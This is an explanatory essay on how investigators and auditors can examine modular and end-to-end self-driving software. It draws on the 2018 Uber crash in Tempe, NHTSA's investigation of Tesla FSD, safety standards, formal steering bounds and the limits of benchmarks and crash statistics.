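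Fixed interfaces also discard information. In an example from Kapse's *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a perception module passes on a box and a class label for each object but nothing about the surrounding scene. Engineers also tend to tune each module for its own score, but a better detection score may do little for planning (Guan, Liu and colleagues, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

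A network trained end to end replaces the chain with one learned function. Kapse describes ALVINN, a 1989 network that took a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a range image of 8 by 32, and used 29 hidden units to choose how sharply to turn. An examiner could see the input images and the steering output, but nothing in between was labelled.

Many newer systems combine modular and end-to-end design. UniAD has parts for detecting objects, mapping, predicting and planning, but training adjusts all of them to improve the final plan. Guan and colleagues classify it as end-to-end, so an auditor can't tell from that label whether a system has readable intermediate outputs.

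### A position that is no longer the position

Joint training can change what a readable output means. Jahncke and Betz (2025), in *MIND-Stack*, built a hybrid for a small model car. A network estimates the car's position and heading from a lidar scan and its previous estimate, and a hand-written controller steers towards a set line. They first trained the network on true positions. Then they trained it to keep the car near the line, by minimising

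α · e² + β · |θₜ − 2θₜ₋₁ + θₜ₋₂| + γ · L_loc

where e is the car's distance from the line, θ is its heading at successive moments, and L_loc is the error in the estimated position and heading. The middle term discourages sudden changes of heading. On five of the six tracks Jahncke and Betz left out the last term, so this stage of training no longer rewarded the network for reporting the true position.

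The car drove better, with its average distance from the line falling by about 46 per cent across the six simulated tracks and from 30.1 to 10.0 cm on one real course. A wrong position can help if the controller reacts too weakly. For example, suppose the controller lets the car run 20 cm wide in a bend. If the network reports 40 cm, the controller steers harder and the car returns to the line. The output is still a position in metres, but an auditor who assumed it was the car's actual position would be wrong.

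Jahncke and Betz noticed this problem, so they run an unaltered copy of the network alongside the retrained one. The copy shows a person where the car is, and comparing the two outputs shows how far the retrained one has drifted. Their results also suggest a simpler remedy. On the first track, retraining the network cut the average distance from 25.8 to 23.3 cm, while adjusting only the controller's two settings cut it to 22.7 cm without changing what the position output means. Doing both cut it to 20.0 cm, so some of the benefit depended on changing the position output.

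### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system had recorded what its modules produced. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used those records to reconstruct the last seconds, and this timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

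| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
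| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system detected her when the car was about 350 feet away, but it never classified her as a pedestrian, and for more than four seconds it placed her outside the car's path.

The third column depends on the second because the system predicted a path from an object's class and its earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. A single position gives no direction of travel, so after each change the system usually treated her as stationary again. When the class stayed the same for long enough, the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It had no rule predicting that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from someone's movement if it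 kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The recorded outputs made this explanation possible. In the video from the car's forward cameras, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. An investigator with just the video and the car's speed might have blamed the darkness.

### Faults in what passed between the parts

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Perception misclassified the pedestrian, which is a fault in one module, but the crash also depended on how prediction used the class. A test that scored each classification separately would have missed that dependence. Ten classifications of a pedestrian as "bicycle" and ten that alternate between "bicycle" and "unknown object" are equally wrong, but under Uber's rule only the steady ones would have left a record of how she was moving. In contract terms, prediction assumed that classes would be stable,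 and perception did not guarantee it.

The braking rules rested on a similar assumption about the human operator. When the system detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent braking, and relied on the operator to step in when the danger was real. The system did not alert her when the delay began, and she had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds.

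The limits on braking would have been a problem even without the delay. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching full braking from none would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. If full braking could not prevent a collision, the system was designed to slow gradually, even if braking hard would soften the impact.

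The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's system drove because nobody had worked out how the two should operate together. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement with its factory braking on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These were the manufacturer's own simulations and they assumed ideal sensors, but the NTSB also cites independent track tests that suggest the factory braking would have helped.

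The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and it also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision. Investigators could use the module records to explain the software's part in the crash, but not why Uber tested with a single operator and supervised her so loosely.

Uber then changed the system to keep an object's history when its class changes. It removed the one-second delay, quadrupled the limit on how fast braking can build up, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records Uber's claim that the new software, run on the sensor data from the crash, would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new software included other changes, so this doesn't show how much keeping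 the history would have helped.

### Investigating Tesla's software

Investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) have made much less information public. FSD is a driver assistance system that the driver has to supervise. When Tesla released version 12 in 2024, it said a single network trained end to end had replaced its city-driving software.

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as fog and sun glare. It has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of nine crashes and about 3.2 million cars. FSD is supposed to detect when its cameras have poor visibility and warn the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's finding that,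 in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the conditions or warn about them until immediately before impact. Tesla's update to this warning system would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA could identify a faulty part here because the warning system has a defined job, regardless of how the driving network is designed. NHTSA was less specific about the driving itself. It found that in crashes of this kind FSD "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle ahead, but losing track of a detected vehicle is a different fault from never detecting it. A reader can distinguish such faults in the Tempe timeline.

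The software's design may not explain this difference. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the case were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting. Uber, by contrast, gave investigators its logs and a replay of the sensor data, and the NTSB published the result. A pipeline with poor logs would be just as hard to investigate, and a hybrid could record its intermediate outputs. Tesla's software also changed during the years the investigation covers, so some of the crashes may not have involved an end-to-end network.

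Some questions about a crash can be answered without intermediate outputs. Investigators of a fatal Tesla crash established that the driver had overridden the software (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). A record of who was in control can answer that question, but it can't show what the software had detected. The quality of such records matters in many cases, since NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that involve driver assistance (The Straits Times, 2026, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*).

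Tesla also argues for using fewer parts. It removed radar from FSD in 2021, and Elon Musk said cameras had become so good that adding radar made the combined signal worse. Jalopnik disagrees, because fog and glare affect radar much less than cameras. Musk's claim could hold in clear weather and fail in fog, so Tesla would need to show results for each condition.

### What the standards ask for

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, summarise four standards that developers use:

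- ISO 26262 assigns safety requirements to components whose ways of failing engineers can list.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned.
- ISO 8800 extends the safety argument to AI components.
- UL 4600 extends it to the autonomous product as a whole.

A developer therefore needs evidence about both the components and the complete vehicle. Much of what went wrong in Tempe falls under ISO 21448, since the system largely did what Uber had designed it to do. Ghalan and colleagues argue that all four standards fit end-to-end networks badly, because the failures of the networks that drive best are the hardest to list. When the NTSB reported on Tempe in 2019, US developers could choose whether to follow federal guidance and whether to submit the safety self-assessment it recommended.

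An auditor can sometimes prove something about an end-to-end network without dividing it. Ghalan and colleagues trained small steering networks in a simulator. At each of many places along a road they took a clear image and an image of the same view in fog, at night or in low sun, and defined every blend of the two as

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_bad − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

They then used the network's weights to calculate limits that its steering could not exceed for any value of s. To find how much error was safe, they started from the spare room in the lane, (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres on each side of the car. At 20 mph, their formula implies that a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up this room in about 1.85 seconds.

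The method found conditions in which a network trained only on clear images failed, without driving the car in them. In one case, the steering was worst at an intermediate strength, so checking only the two captured images would have missed the problem. The largest network had about 100,000 units and controlled only the steering, at a constant speed. A blend of day and night images is also not the same as an image of dusk. Such a proof bounds the network's behavior but does not explain it to an auditor.

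### When modules depend on each other's conclusions

Ullrich and colleagues see a limit to checking modules separately, even in a pipeline. They compare a motorway with a street where a school bus is waiting just after lessons end and a child may step out between parked cars. Perception correctly reports the same free road ahead in both scenes, but driving at full speed is safe only on the motorway.

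Newer designs deal with this by sending information backwards as well as forwards. An assessment of the whole scene guides where perception is focused, and the car's own plan affects its predictions about other drivers. Suppose the car plans to pull out at a junction. The prediction module takes that plan as given and predicts that an approaching driver will slow down. The planning module then accepts the plan because of that prediction. Every value the modules exchange could be within its permitted range. Ullrich and colleagues call this circular reasoning and warn that separate checks of the modules can miss it. They also report that predictions based on the car's own plan tend to make it drive more aggressively.

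The step-by-step argument for the aeroplane on the taxiway avoided circular reasoning because it began with the aeroplane at a known position. An auditor would need similar independent evidence for the junction, such as how often approaching drivers actually slow down.

### Why benchmarks and crash rates don't settle it

Published evidence about end-to-end planners comes largely from benchmarks. Guan and colleagues left purely proprietary systems out of their survey when developers had not released enough technical detail to compare them, so it covers research systems better than cars on sale. They also warn about open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with the path a human driver took. If the human passed a parked van with 1 metre to spare, a plan that passes it at 1.9 metres and one that passes it at 0.1 metres get the same score, because both are 0.9 metres off. Open-loop tests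 also never put the car in the situations that its own mistakes would create, whereas closed-loop simulations do, because each decision affects what the car meets next.

Kapse tried to determine which design suits which purpose by applying twelve yes-or-no criteria to ten published driving systems. According to the abstract, the method correctly recommended seven of the ten designs, but in the list of contributions, seven is the number of "correct or partial" recommendations. Both counts measure only how often the criteria agree with what engineers built, which may not have been the safest choice.

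Differences in crash rates between whole fleets are hard to attribute to software design, because the fleets differ in many other ways. Suppose two systems are equally safe, with four crashes per million miles on city streets and one on motorways. A fleet that does 90 per cent of its driving in cities will have 3.7 crashes per million miles, and one that does 10 per cent there will have 1.3, so the second will look almost three times as safe. Sensors, speed, weather and rules for reporting crashes can also distort the comparison, and a supervising driver prevents some crashes that would otherwise count against the software. To isolate the effect of architecture, a company would have to run both designs in the same cars, with the same training data, on the same roads.

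It would also need a great deal of driving. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation that, on a motorway with one fatal crash per 662 million kilometres, showing a statistically significant improvement would take about 6.62 billion kilometres of tests. In April 2025, Tesla said that a ride service for its employees had covered over 15,000 miles (about 24,000 kilometres) and was helping it to validate its networks. That distance could expose common faults but is far too short to estimate the rate of fatal crashes.

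A fault can stay hidden even after long experience. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in Uber's records, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car. Those counts did not reveal that the system discarded its record of a person's movements whenever it reclassified that person.
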